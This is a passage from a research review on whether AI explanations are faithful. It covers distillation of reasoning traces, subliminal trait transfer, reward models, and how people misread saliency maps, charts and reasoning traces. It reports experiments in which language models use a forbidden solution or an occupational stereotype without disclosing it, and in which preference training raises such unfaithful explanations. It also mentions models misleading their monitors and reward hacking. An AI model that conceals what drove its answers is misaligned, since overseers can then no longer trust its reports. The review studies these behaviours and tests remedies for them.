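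Later results are more encouraging in some respects. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, planted cues in the training data and found that models trained with explanations relied on them less. Planted cues are a favourable case, because people explaining the right answer have no reason to mention them. Natural shortcuts are harder to separate from the explanation, since someone explaining why a sleeping man is not playing football, for example, will probably use the word "sleeping".

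Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, trained about 700 models and tested them on 19 datasets that differed from the training data, including news summaries and claims about climate change. A few examples per label often worked about as well as the full training set. The choice of training dataset mattered more than how the researchers picked examples from it. Training on a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3 led to better average performance than training on sentence pairs with human explanations. All the models had learned to write explanations, so the results do not show whether explanations reduced the use of shortcuts. Models that predicted labels more accurately also tended to write explanations that people would find plausible, but a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model chose its label.

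### Explanations before the answer

When a model writes its explanation before its answer, it can use the explanation, because the intermediate steps are part of the text from which it predicts the answer. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this order on 18 datasets. For each dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for 20,000 questions, and the researchers kept only the explanations that led to the correct answer. They then trained one copy of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on explanations and answers, and another on answers alone.

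Accuracy improved by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 datasets overall, mostly those with tasks that need little reasoning, such as judging sentiment. Explanations from newer, stronger models still harmed performance on some tasks.

Explanations had a better effect on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. Explanations improved calibration on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five where it improved most, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 51 percentage points after training on answers alone and 6 points after training with explanations.

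This helps anyone deciding when to trust the model. However, the study didn't measure whether the explanations were faithful or whether the model used fewer shortcuts.

### Learning from another model's reasoning traces

Training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher" is called distillation. Developers collect the teacher's reasoning traces, usually discard those that end in a wrong answer, and train the student to reproduce the rest. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested the common assumption that a trace teaches well because it is a good explanation, using questions about which events happened at the same time. Each question came with a list of facts, and answering it usually took one or two of them.

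They compared four kinds of training text, always paired with the correct answer:

- the full traces of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek;
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini;
- explanations of the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the traces;
- short traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts, and which are correct by construction.

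The R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four student models, all except Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces and a set of deliberately incorrect ones were among the worst.

The researchers also recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person saw five examples and rated the traces from 1 to 5. Higher ratings are better in the first four rows of the table and worse in the last two.

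| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

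The traces that people found hardest to read were usually the best training material. The paper calls these figures medians, although values such as 4.84 look more like averages. It lists the two rows about gaps and facts under "faithfulness", but they measure how the text seemed to a reader, which this report calls plausibility. People can also misread a trace they find clear.

The evidence is also thin because it comes from one dataset and five examples per person, and the only significance tests compare R1 traces with the program's correct ones. The R1 traces were much longer than the summaries, and a student that writes more before answering has more room for intermediate steps. The study did not separate this effect of length from the effect of readability. The result supports the claim that readers' ratings are a poor guide to which traces will teach a student best, but not the broader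 claim that unreadable text is good for models.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend that developers use traces only to improve performance and produce explanations for users separately. They note that OpenAI's gpt-oss models already write a trace and a separate summary for users. But the summary is one step further from the model's computation than the trace, and someone would still have to test whether it is faithful.

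#### Do the traces have to be right?

Language models can learn from reasoning traces even when the traces end in the wrong answer. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a student model with seven billion parameters raised its first-attempt success rate from 30.7% to 43.8% after training only on a smaller teacher model's failed attempts. A larger student reached 50.3% after training on failed attempts and 53.5% after training on successful ones. A failed attempt may contain many sound steps before the mistake, and a student can learn from those steps the general habit of working through a problem.

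Other work finds that the quality of the reasoning does matter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the teacher's explanations fail to support their answers or add nothing to them. The student then gets no benefit from the explanation and learns to link features of the question directly to the answer. To address this, they train the student to answer from correct explanations and to revise incorrect ones. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites a related finding from Lee and colleagues that reasoning written to fit an already known answer can make distillation worse even though the answer is right.

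These findings may be compatible, because the steps in a failed attempt did produce its answer, while a justification written afterwards can skip the work the answer required. If this explains the findings, filtering traces by their final answers removes some useful traces and keeps some harmful ones. But no experiment here compares failed attempts with after-the-fact justifications on the same questions.

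#### Biases that pass from teacher to student

A student model can also pick up its teacher's biases. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-trained models. Toxic responses rose less, from 17.7% to 20.3%, and the distilled models leaked less private information. These figures are averages over models that may differ in other ways, so they don't prove that the stereotypes came from the reasoning traces.

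Experiments on "subliminal learning" control the teacher model more tightly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes the original demonstration, in which researchers instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of whole numbers. A student model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. The same procedure can pass on unsafe behaviour.

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) extended this to worked solutions of school mathematics problems. The researchers removed every solution that named the thing the teacher preferred, but the students still acquired the preference. Their accuracy on new problems stayed within one percentage point of that of students whose teacher had no such preference, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the difference. Reading the solutions would not have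 exposed it either, because they were about arithmetic.

The effect is much weaker when teacher and student are different models, so a developer who distils from another company's system faces less risk. Even so, an inspector can't conclude that a set of traces is unbiased just by reading it.

### Why a reward model cannot check faithfulness

Imitation needs examples to copy. Reward-based training lets the model write its own responses and reinforces the ones that score well. Since people are too slow to score millions of responses, developers train a reward model on pairs in which a person preferred one response to the other. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the other, a common objective is

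$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward model learns to give higher scores to whatever people preferred.

A reward model's score depends only on the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. Suppose two systems read chest scans, one using the lungs and the other using the hospital's token, and both write in identical words that there is a hazy area in the lower right lung. The reward model must give both responses the same score, because it receives the same $x$ and $y$. More training data or a larger reward model can't change this. A human judge who sees only the text can't distinguish the two systems either. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* about any evaluator that compresses many qualities into one score, since it can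 score a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same.

This does harm mainly because judges often have opinions about how a model reached its answer. They may dislike an explanation that mentions a stereotype or discloses that the model broke a rule. If using the stereotype or breaking the rule also makes the preferred answer more likely, the highest-scoring response does so without disclosing it.

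Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human approval can lead models to write explanations that mislead evaluators who have little time to check them, so approval can rise more than correctness does.

### The forbidden solution and the stereotyped pronoun

In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov built two tasks that showed whether a model had used something it was told to ignore. The same three researchers also guided a text classifier's attention.

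The first task, "Math Book", gives the model an algebra problem with multiple-choice answers. The prompt also contains a short "book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one the model must solve. The model is instructed not to use these solutions. In the second task, "BiasQA", the model picks a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about people such as a client and a toolmaker. It is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about occupations.

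To measure how much the model relied on the forbidden cue, the researchers also ran each prompt without it. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". If accuracy or the rate of stereotyped pronouns is higher with the cue, the model is using it, and faithful explanations should acknowledge the cue about as often as the model uses it. A second language model checked whether each explanation did.

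The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 broke the rule before any further training. It solved 74.8% of the problems when the prompt included the solution and 56.7% when it didn't, but acknowledged using the solution in only 1.6% of its responses.

#### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to apply a reward model is to have the language model write several responses and keep the one with the highest score. As the number of responses increased from 1 to 16, accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the forbidden solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. On BiasQA, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and acknowledgement went from 23.3% to 30.3%.

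Much of the rise to 93.6% in the Math Book results came from better selection rather than more cheating. Selection also improved accuracy on prompts without the solution, as it should if the reward model can recognise good mathematics, and the advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. However, almost none of the remaining cheating was disclosed.

BiasQA provides stronger evidence. On questions without the occupation, the rate of stereotyped answers hardly changed, while the occupation's effect on that rate grew from 7.6 points to 20.9. The reward model selected answers that depended on the stereotype, despite the instruction.

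A separate test suggests why. The researchers had a larger model write different responses to 200 of the algebra problems, then scored them with the reward model. When the prompt did not forbid using the solutions, correct responses scored well whether or not they admitted using them. When the prompt did forbid it, correct responses that admitted using the solutions scored lower than those that did not, so the reward model enforced the rule only against responses that admitted breaking it.

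#### Training on the reward model's preferences

Selection leaves the language model unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues also trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works on pairs of responses. For each prompt, the model wrote ten responses, and the pair consisted of the ones with the highest and lowest scores. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a copy from before training, DPO minimises

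$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The loss falls as the high-scoring response becomes more likely and the low-scoring one less likely, relative to the original model. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can drift from the original. Here too, the training signal contains no information about why the model gave its answer.

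The researchers used two reward models and measured the trained models by their single most likely response and by the majority of 16 responses. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden cue had a larger effect after training than before, while acknowledgement of it rose by less or fell.

They also counted individual unfaithful explanations. A response counted if it gave the cued answer, did not acknowledge the cue, and changed when the cue was removed. The table shows the percentage of such responses, using the majority of 16. The last two columns include the remedy described below.

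| Task and reward model | Before training | After DPO | DPO, disclosure if answers differ | DPO, disclosure if the cue explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, smaller | 27.2 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 31.6 |
| Math Book, larger | 27.2 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 32.5 |
| BiasQA, smaller | 14.1 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| BiasQA, larger | 14.1 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 11.7 |

On BiasQA, preference training with the smaller reward model reduced the share of unfaithful explanations, but training with the larger one nearly doubled it. Reward models differ in how heavily they penalise explanations that admit following the cue and in how highly they score the cued answer, so whether training makes explanations more or less faithful can depend on which reward model a developer uses.

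### Telling the reward model what the answer depended on

The proposed remedy gives the reward model the missing information. It has four steps:

1. The language model responds to the full prompt.
2. It responds again to a version without the cue.
3. If the answer has changed, the system adds a sentence to the first response that admits to using the solutions or the stereotype.
4. The reward model scores the response with the added sentence.

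Ferreira and colleagues call this a causal attribution because it rests on changing the input and observing the result, like the test of adding the token to a scan or removing it. A model can no longer raise its score by failing to disclose an influence, since the system discloses it automatically.

The two answers can also differ by chance, because the model samples its words at random. One version of the remedy still adds the sentence whenever they differ. A stricter version adds it only when the first answer matches the cue and the second does not. This prevents some cases where the sentence would be added wrongly, but it requires knowing which answer the cue favours.

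When the larger reward model chose the best of 16 responses, the stricter version removed 41% of the cue's effect on Math Book and 71% on BiasQA, compared with 9% and 32% for the looser version. Adding the confession to every response did very little, so the benefit came from adding it to the right responses, not from its wording.

With DPO, both versions of the remedy in the table reduced unfaithful explanations on BiasQA to below the level before training, but on Math Book even the stricter version left them above that level. Counting the comparisons that used the single most likely response, the remedy led to fewer unfaithful explanations than plain DPO in 14 of 16. A smaller Llama model gave similar results. On multiple-choice questions about software, the remedy gave models trained on Math Book a slight and inconsistent advantage.

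The model that detected acknowledgements agreed with the researchers on 95 of 100 Math Book responses but only 79 of 100 BiasQA responses. On BiasQA, it tended to find acknowledgements that weren't there, which would make the explanations look more faithful than they were.

A larger obstacle is that someone has to know the cue in advance and be able to remove it cleanly. Removing every sign of which hospital produced a scan is much harder than replacing "toolmaker" with "person", and an engineer who didn't suspect that the hospital mattered would not try. Ferreira and colleagues propose having a language model search each prompt for a list of protected attributes and rewrite the prompt without them, but the list would still need to include the right attributes.

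Another approach is to find out what the reward model responds to and correct it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose reasons why one response outscored another, such as a more confident tone. It checks each reason by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. For one reward model and one version of the explainer, training on the reasons that passed raised the share of proposed reasons that passed both checks from 32% to 48%.

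They then added the superficial features to worse responses and trained the reward model to still prefer the better ones. They report that this made the reward model harder to exploit and left its general judgement largely intact. A reward model trained this way may stop favouring a confident tone, but its input is still only text, which doesn't show whether a confident explanation is true of the model that wrote it.

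Developers can also leave the reasoning trace out of the reward. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) cites DeepSeek R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, whose training rewarded correct solutions and ignored the content of the traces. This removes the incentive to write a trace that pleases a judge. The incentive is real, since Ferreira and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models under training produced traces that misled the system monitoring them. But ignoring the trace doesn't make it faithful. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward for correct answers alone gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a sound derivation. On Math Book, a model that copied the forbidden solution would earn the full reward whatever it wrote beforehand.

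## How people misread explanations

Even a faithful explanation can give readers a false idea of the model. A radiologist looking at a map of the scan classifier may misjudge how strongly it highlights the token, or she may see the highlight correctly but draw a conclusion that the map can't support. Both errors occur before she decides whether to accept the explanation. Researchers have found such errors when people read coloured text, charts and reasoning traces.

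### Reading coloured words

Explanations of text classifiers often colour each word by its attribution, with deeper red for more influence. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read the colours as intended. They showed 150 short review sentences to each of 50 online workers, who understood that a model was classifying the sentiment. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random and differed between workers, so the ratings covered many shades on many kinds of word.

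No rating is correct for a given shade of pink. The researchers therefore asked whether anything else about a word predicted its rating once they had accounted for its colour. They used a generalised additive mixed model, which treats each rating as a rough reading of a hidden score $z$:

$$z = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{sentence}}$$

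Each $f$ is a smooth curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The term $u$ accounts for people who rate everything high, and $v$ for sentences that tend to get high ratings. Six cut-off points turn the hidden score into a rating, so a score between the third and fourth becomes a 4. If people read only the colours, every curve except $f_1$ would be flat.

Ratings also varied with word length, rising up to about eight letters and then falling. The researchers think the rise occurred because longer words sit in larger coloured boxes. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually over the session. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. A word's rating also depended on how its colour ranked within the sentence, and one participant explained a low rating by saying that other words were darker.

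*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task with Wikipedia sentences and a model that supposedly separated facts from non-facts. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect in four of the two papers' experiments.

| Factor | English reviews, random colours | German sentences, random colours | English reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random colours |
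|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How late in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colour rank in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |

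Word length was the only factor that had an effect in every experiment, including a fifth that used SHAP values. With this many tests, an effect that appears only once may be due to chance.

The distortions were also small next to the effect of colour. In the first experiment, the curve for colour covered by far the widest range of the hidden score. Its test statistic was 729, against about 4 for word length, though this statistic measures the strength of the evidence more than the size of the effect. Capital letters had one of the clearer effects in German. A word entirely in capitals scored 1.91 higher on the hidden scale than a lower-case word, although the standard error was 0.96.

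Some of these ratings may reflect doubt rather than misreading. Participants were asked how important the word had been to the model, and a reader can see a colour correctly without believing it. One participant gave a full stop a 3 despite its red colour because they couldn't see why it would matter. That suspicion was reasonable because the colours were random. But real models do rely on punctuation and other odd cues, and a reader who gives these low ratings will underestimate the shortcuts that the explanation might expose. Doubt about the model is less likely to explain the effect of word length.

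#### The influence of neighbouring words

Attribution methods usually score single words, but people read phrases. If an explanation colours "New" dark red and "York" pale pink, the reader may not treat the two scores as separate. Jacovi and colleagues added the colours of the words on either side of the rated word to the statistical model. They used both grammar and how often the words occur together to distinguish neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word from unrelated ones.

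In the experiment with random colours, which had 64 participants, a dark word on the left made a moderately coloured word in the same phrase seem more important. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so a pale word looked even less important beside a dark one. Words on the right in the same phrase had no detectable effect with random colours, but among the 36 people who saw SHAP values, they raised or lowered ratings depending on the colour of the rated word. Two of the three significant effects with random colours were only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049). The experiments are good evidence that neighbouring words affect ratings, but a designer couldn't use them to predict the direction of the error in a new display.

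#### Corrected colours and bar charts

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways of improving the display. Each of 60 new participants saw 50 sentences in ordinary colours, 50 in corrected colours and 50 with bar charts. To correct the colours, they used the model fitted to the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker. This removed an estimated 84% to 100% of the distortion in three example sentences, as calculated with the same model.

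Real readers benefited less. Corrected colours stopped ratings from drifting upward over the session, but word length still distorted the ratings about as much as before, in a different pattern. The bar charts eliminated the effect of word length, probably because the bars were all the same width and separate from the text. Neither display fixed most of the other distortions. The researchers had expected the fixed top and bottom of each bar to stop people from comparing words within a sentence, but people still compared them.

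### Charts of a biased loan model

Ratings of single words don't show whether a reader has understood a decision. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested this with charts of a model that recommends loans based on age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. The model recommended a loan for 24% of the men in a test set and 1.4% of the women.

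Each participant saw seven decisions explained with one type of chart. The last decision compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan. After each decision, participants said what the model had recommended, which feature mattered most and which features pushed it towards yes or no. Correct answers counted towards a comprehension score. Further questions measured perceived bias and trust. The table gives the averages for 438 people, roughly 73 per chart type.

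| Chart | What it displays | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars to the left and right for each feature, with a table of values | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Stacked arrows that add up to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions in a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
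| Ceteris-paribus profiles | A curve for each feature, showing how the output changes with it | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | A rule that fixes the prediction, with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Comprehension scores averaged 39.0 for the charts that state each feature's contribution and 23.5 for the two that leave the reader to infer it. People judged their own understanding poorly, as the correlation between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they did was only 0.33. Some readers also found it odd that SHAP uses red for contributions towards approval and blue for those against.

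People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less, with a correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues propose that understanding makes the bias visible and that the bias then reduces trust. Their statistical analysis divides the relationship into two parts. One extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and one extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The path through perceived bias is therefore

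$$0.27 \times (-2.35) \approx -0.63$$

points of trust for each point of comprehension. The remaining direct effect was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This analysis can't establish the direction of cause, because people who already distrust a model may look harder for bias. The two measures also overlap, because the bias score includes disagreement with the statement that the model is fair, and someone who calls a model unfair is unlikely to say they trust it to decide loans. So Kaufman and colleagues ran three controlled comparisons with new versions of the charts. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations.

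| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a busier chart in place of a simplified one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The fairer model recommended loans at similar rates for men and women and for older and younger people. Participants trusted it more, so the inverse relation doesn't mean that understanding a model generally lowers trust in it. The loss of trust was appropriate here. But none of the comparisons varied how well people understood the fairer model, so they don't show whether a clearer chart would have increased trust in it.

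The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on such charts. The busier version showed extra curves when readers moved the mouse over a feature. With it, readers answered almost as many questions correctly as with the simplified version, but they noticed less bias and trusted the same biased model more. A company could choose the busier version for this reason, or because it contains more information.

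Some readers also called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age appeared in the list of features. They mistook a feature's presence in the chart for proof that the model used it against someone. The study doesn't show how well people would recognize a less familiar bias, since the mention of sex in a loan decision already makes people suspicious.

### Following a model's written reasoning

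Readers can also misread a reasoning trace, even though it is ordinary prose rather than colours or charts. Prose encourages them to assume that each sentence follows from the earlier ones as it would if a person had written it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on.

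They first had to find the true dependences. They collected traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school mathematics problems, and split them into sentences. For a target sentence $s_t$ and an earlier sentence $s_c$, they deleted $s_c$, kept everything else before the target, and had the model write the next sentence again. If $M$ is the model and $q$ the problem, the target depends on $s_c$ when

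$$M(q, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1,\dots,s_{c-1},s_{c+1},\dots,s_{t-1})$$

where $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always chose its most likely next word, so random sampling could not cause a difference. A second language model scored the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between. They also skipped the sentence just before the target, because a model that loses it will simply write it again.

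Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question marked four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the replacement for the target would begin. They could earn a bonus for doing well.

Participants picked the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A scientific education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference to accuracy. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

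Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% on traces from Qwen3. A score below chance means that readers' intuitions led them to choose the wrong sentence more often than random guessing would have.

In one of the study's examples of this misreading, the problem concerns a man who runs three sprints three times a week, and the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The right answer is the sentence in which the model writes that it will go step by step, because without it the model starts on a different plan. Another option looks like the obvious source because it already gives the same distance.

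The example also shows a limit of the deletion test. The problem itself states the length of the sprint, so the model still has that information after the sentence repeating it is deleted. A reader who picks that sentence may be right that the model needs the information but wrong about the effect of deleting one copy. The erasure tests for attributions have the same weakness. The study also measures changes to the next sentence, but the model might still reach the same answer through different steps. The study does show that readers can't reliably predict the effect of small edits to a trace, which is a serious problem for anyone who reads a trace to find the step that caused an error.

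#### Traces written for the reader

If ordinary traces are hard to follow, developers could ask models for clearer ones. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) had Llama 3.3 write its solutions as separate steps, each with a stated goal, premises and a partial result. Readers could click a statement to highlight the earlier ones it cited. If they corrected a step, the model kept the steps before it and rewrote the solution from there.

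Eighty people checked four solutions to mathematics problems, two of them wrong. One group saw the structured traces and the other saw ordinary ones.

| Measure | Structured traces | Ordinary traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right, among people who spotted a mistake | 36% | 60% |

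Only the first two differences were statistically significant, so people found the structured traces easier and more useful but did not judge the solutions any better. The last row covers only the people who recognised at least one wrong solution, who were 13 of the 37 with structured traces and 24 of the 43 with ordinary ones. The study is too small to show that structure does harm. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of structure, because the structured traces were about three times as long.

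The ratings would have misled a developer who relied on them, much as readability ratings were a poor guide to which traces make good training material. The clickable links also need care, because the model writes them along with the rest of the text. They show which statements the model cites, but nobody ran the deletion test to check whether its next step depended on those statements.

### Models of how readers reason

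Most of these experiments measure readers' errors but not the reasoning behind them. Two studies from the National University of Singapore try to reconstruct that reasoning. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud during a simulation task, predicting a model's output from a short table of attributes and an explanation. One version of the explanation gave each attribute a positive or negative score, for or against the prediction. A simpler version showed only the positive scores. The researchers identified four strategies and wrote a program for each.

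The programs share a model of memory in which the reader compares the new case with earlier ones. An earlier case has the weight

$$S = e^{-\alpha d + A}, \qquad A = -\lambda \ln(\Delta t)$$

where $d$ is how different the two cases are, $\Delta t$ is the time since the reader saw the earlier one, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply differences count. With $\lambda$ set to 0.5, a case that is four times as old counts half as much. Below a certain level of $A$ the reader has forgotten the case altogether. The cases that remain vote on the answer in proportion to their weights.

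The researchers then collected answers from 335 people online, using data on wine, forests and incomes, and found the strategy that best matched each person's answers in each session. The table shows the results for people who saw only positive scores.

| Strategy | What the reader does | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Works out which answer each score favours, then adds the scores up | 37–39% |
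| Sensitive-features categorisation | Ignores the explanation and recalls cases that match on a few fixed attributes | 22–35% |
| Salient-features categorisation | Recalls cases that match on whichever attributes have the highest scores | 18–37% |
| Importance categorisation | Looks for patterns in the scores and ignores the attributes' values | 3–7% |

Adding up the scores gave the most correct predictions. Importance categorisation is a clear misreading. For example, one student decided that a wine was of the first type whenever "vinegar taint" had a higher score than alcohol. When the scores were signed, everyone whose answers fitted a strategy added them up. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that people also need to see the evidence against a prediction, and that saliency methods that cut off negative values, such as Grad-CAM, may be harder to interpret for this reason.

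CoAX fits people's individual answers well, but not as decisively as the paper claims. When people had signed scores, CoAX gave their actual answers an average probability of about 73%, compared with about 65% for the best of three ordinary machine learning models. Its lead was larger when they saw only positive scores (about 68% against 55%) and slightly smaller when they saw no explanation (about 63% against 56%). But a flexible program can match 18 answers partly by luck, so the researchers also used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each adjustable parameter and is better when lower. With signed scores, CoAX scored 25.7, worse than two of its rivals (21.3 and 22.3). In the other two conditions, it was ahead by only about one point.

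The paper also reports a correlation of 0.988 between the average accuracy of simulated and real participants, but the simulated participants used settings fitted to the real ones, so this is a weaker test than it seems. CoAX probably understates how often people misread explanations, because the researchers excluded 165 of the 500 volunteers for failing questions about the display, and random guessing was the best fit for 14% of those who remained.

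*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), the same group's second study, compares two ways of summarising a whole model, a list of attribute weights and a decision tree. Participants had to predict the model's output and also change one attribute so that the output would change. The researchers identified seven strategies among 24 students. With weights, for instance, some people did approximate arithmetic and others only considered the direction in which the main attributes pushed the output. To change an output, some worked backwards from the weights or moved a value across a threshold in the tree, while others used whatever came to mind most easily, which worked worst.

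Their program, CoXAM, assumes that people choose whichever strategy offers the best balance between being right and being quick. In a test with 340 people and 27,600 answers, it matched the answers better than four simpler stand-ins, even after the penalty for extra parameters. It also reproduced most of the main findings:

- Weights helped more with wine, where the attributes mostly add up, and trees helped more with mushrooms, where they interact.
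- People could use a tree in front of them but had trouble remembering it.
- Changing an output was harder than predicting one.

Neither program accounts for a reader's prior opinions. Both studies used topics that participants knew little about and replaced labels such as "poisonous" with neutral ones. A radiologist who has her own view of a scan may not use any of these strategies.

### Conclusions beyond an explanation's scope

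A reader can also understand an explanation fully and still use it to answer a question it doesn't address. Suppose a lender's SHAP chart shows that an applicant's number of credit cards counted against her. She may conclude that she should get more cards, or fewer, but the chart supports neither conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a feature's SHAP value can be compatible with any response by the model to a change in that feature.

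Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that decides whether to raise a customer's credit limit. Each person saw three explanations:

- SHAP scores for the features.
- A counterfactual, which lists changes that would reverse the decision.
- Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot how the model's score for one customer changes as one feature varies.

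The participants generally answered correctly when an explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they often failed to notice and made up a plausible rule for reading the answer off the chart. Some, for example, judged a feature's importance by the look of its ICE curve. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide details of their construction that readers need to interpret them.

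Researchers don't always agree on what an explanation can show. Kaufman and colleagues taught their participants to judge a feature's importance from how much the ICE curve for one customer (also called a ceteris-paribus profile) varies. They counted the answers towards comprehension, while acknowledging that the designers had not meant the curves to show importance. Some of the low comprehension scores for those curves may therefore be due to an unsuitable question.

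Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct their mistakes. Xuan and colleagues gave the nine participants a dashboard with all three explanations, and then a chatbot that chose an explanation to suit each question. Both could supply the missing information, but neither showed people that their earlier conclusion had no basis. Someone who has inferred a feature's importance from an ICE curve can then look at the SHAP scores and still think that the curve shows importance.

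The researchers' own system, Explanation Navigator, deals with the old explanation before offering a new one. When a user asks for something that the current explanation can't provide, it does the following:

1. It states what the current explanation covers.
2. It explains why the user's conclusion doesn't follow.
3. It offers another explanation that does answer the question.

In an online test with 316 people, the system made them significantly better at recognising when SHAP scores or ICE curves could not support a conclusion. That is a more direct measure of misreading than trust or satisfaction. But the system detects mistakes only from the user's questions, so it can't correct a conclusion the user doesn't ask about.

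## How beliefs and biased advice affect acceptance of explanations

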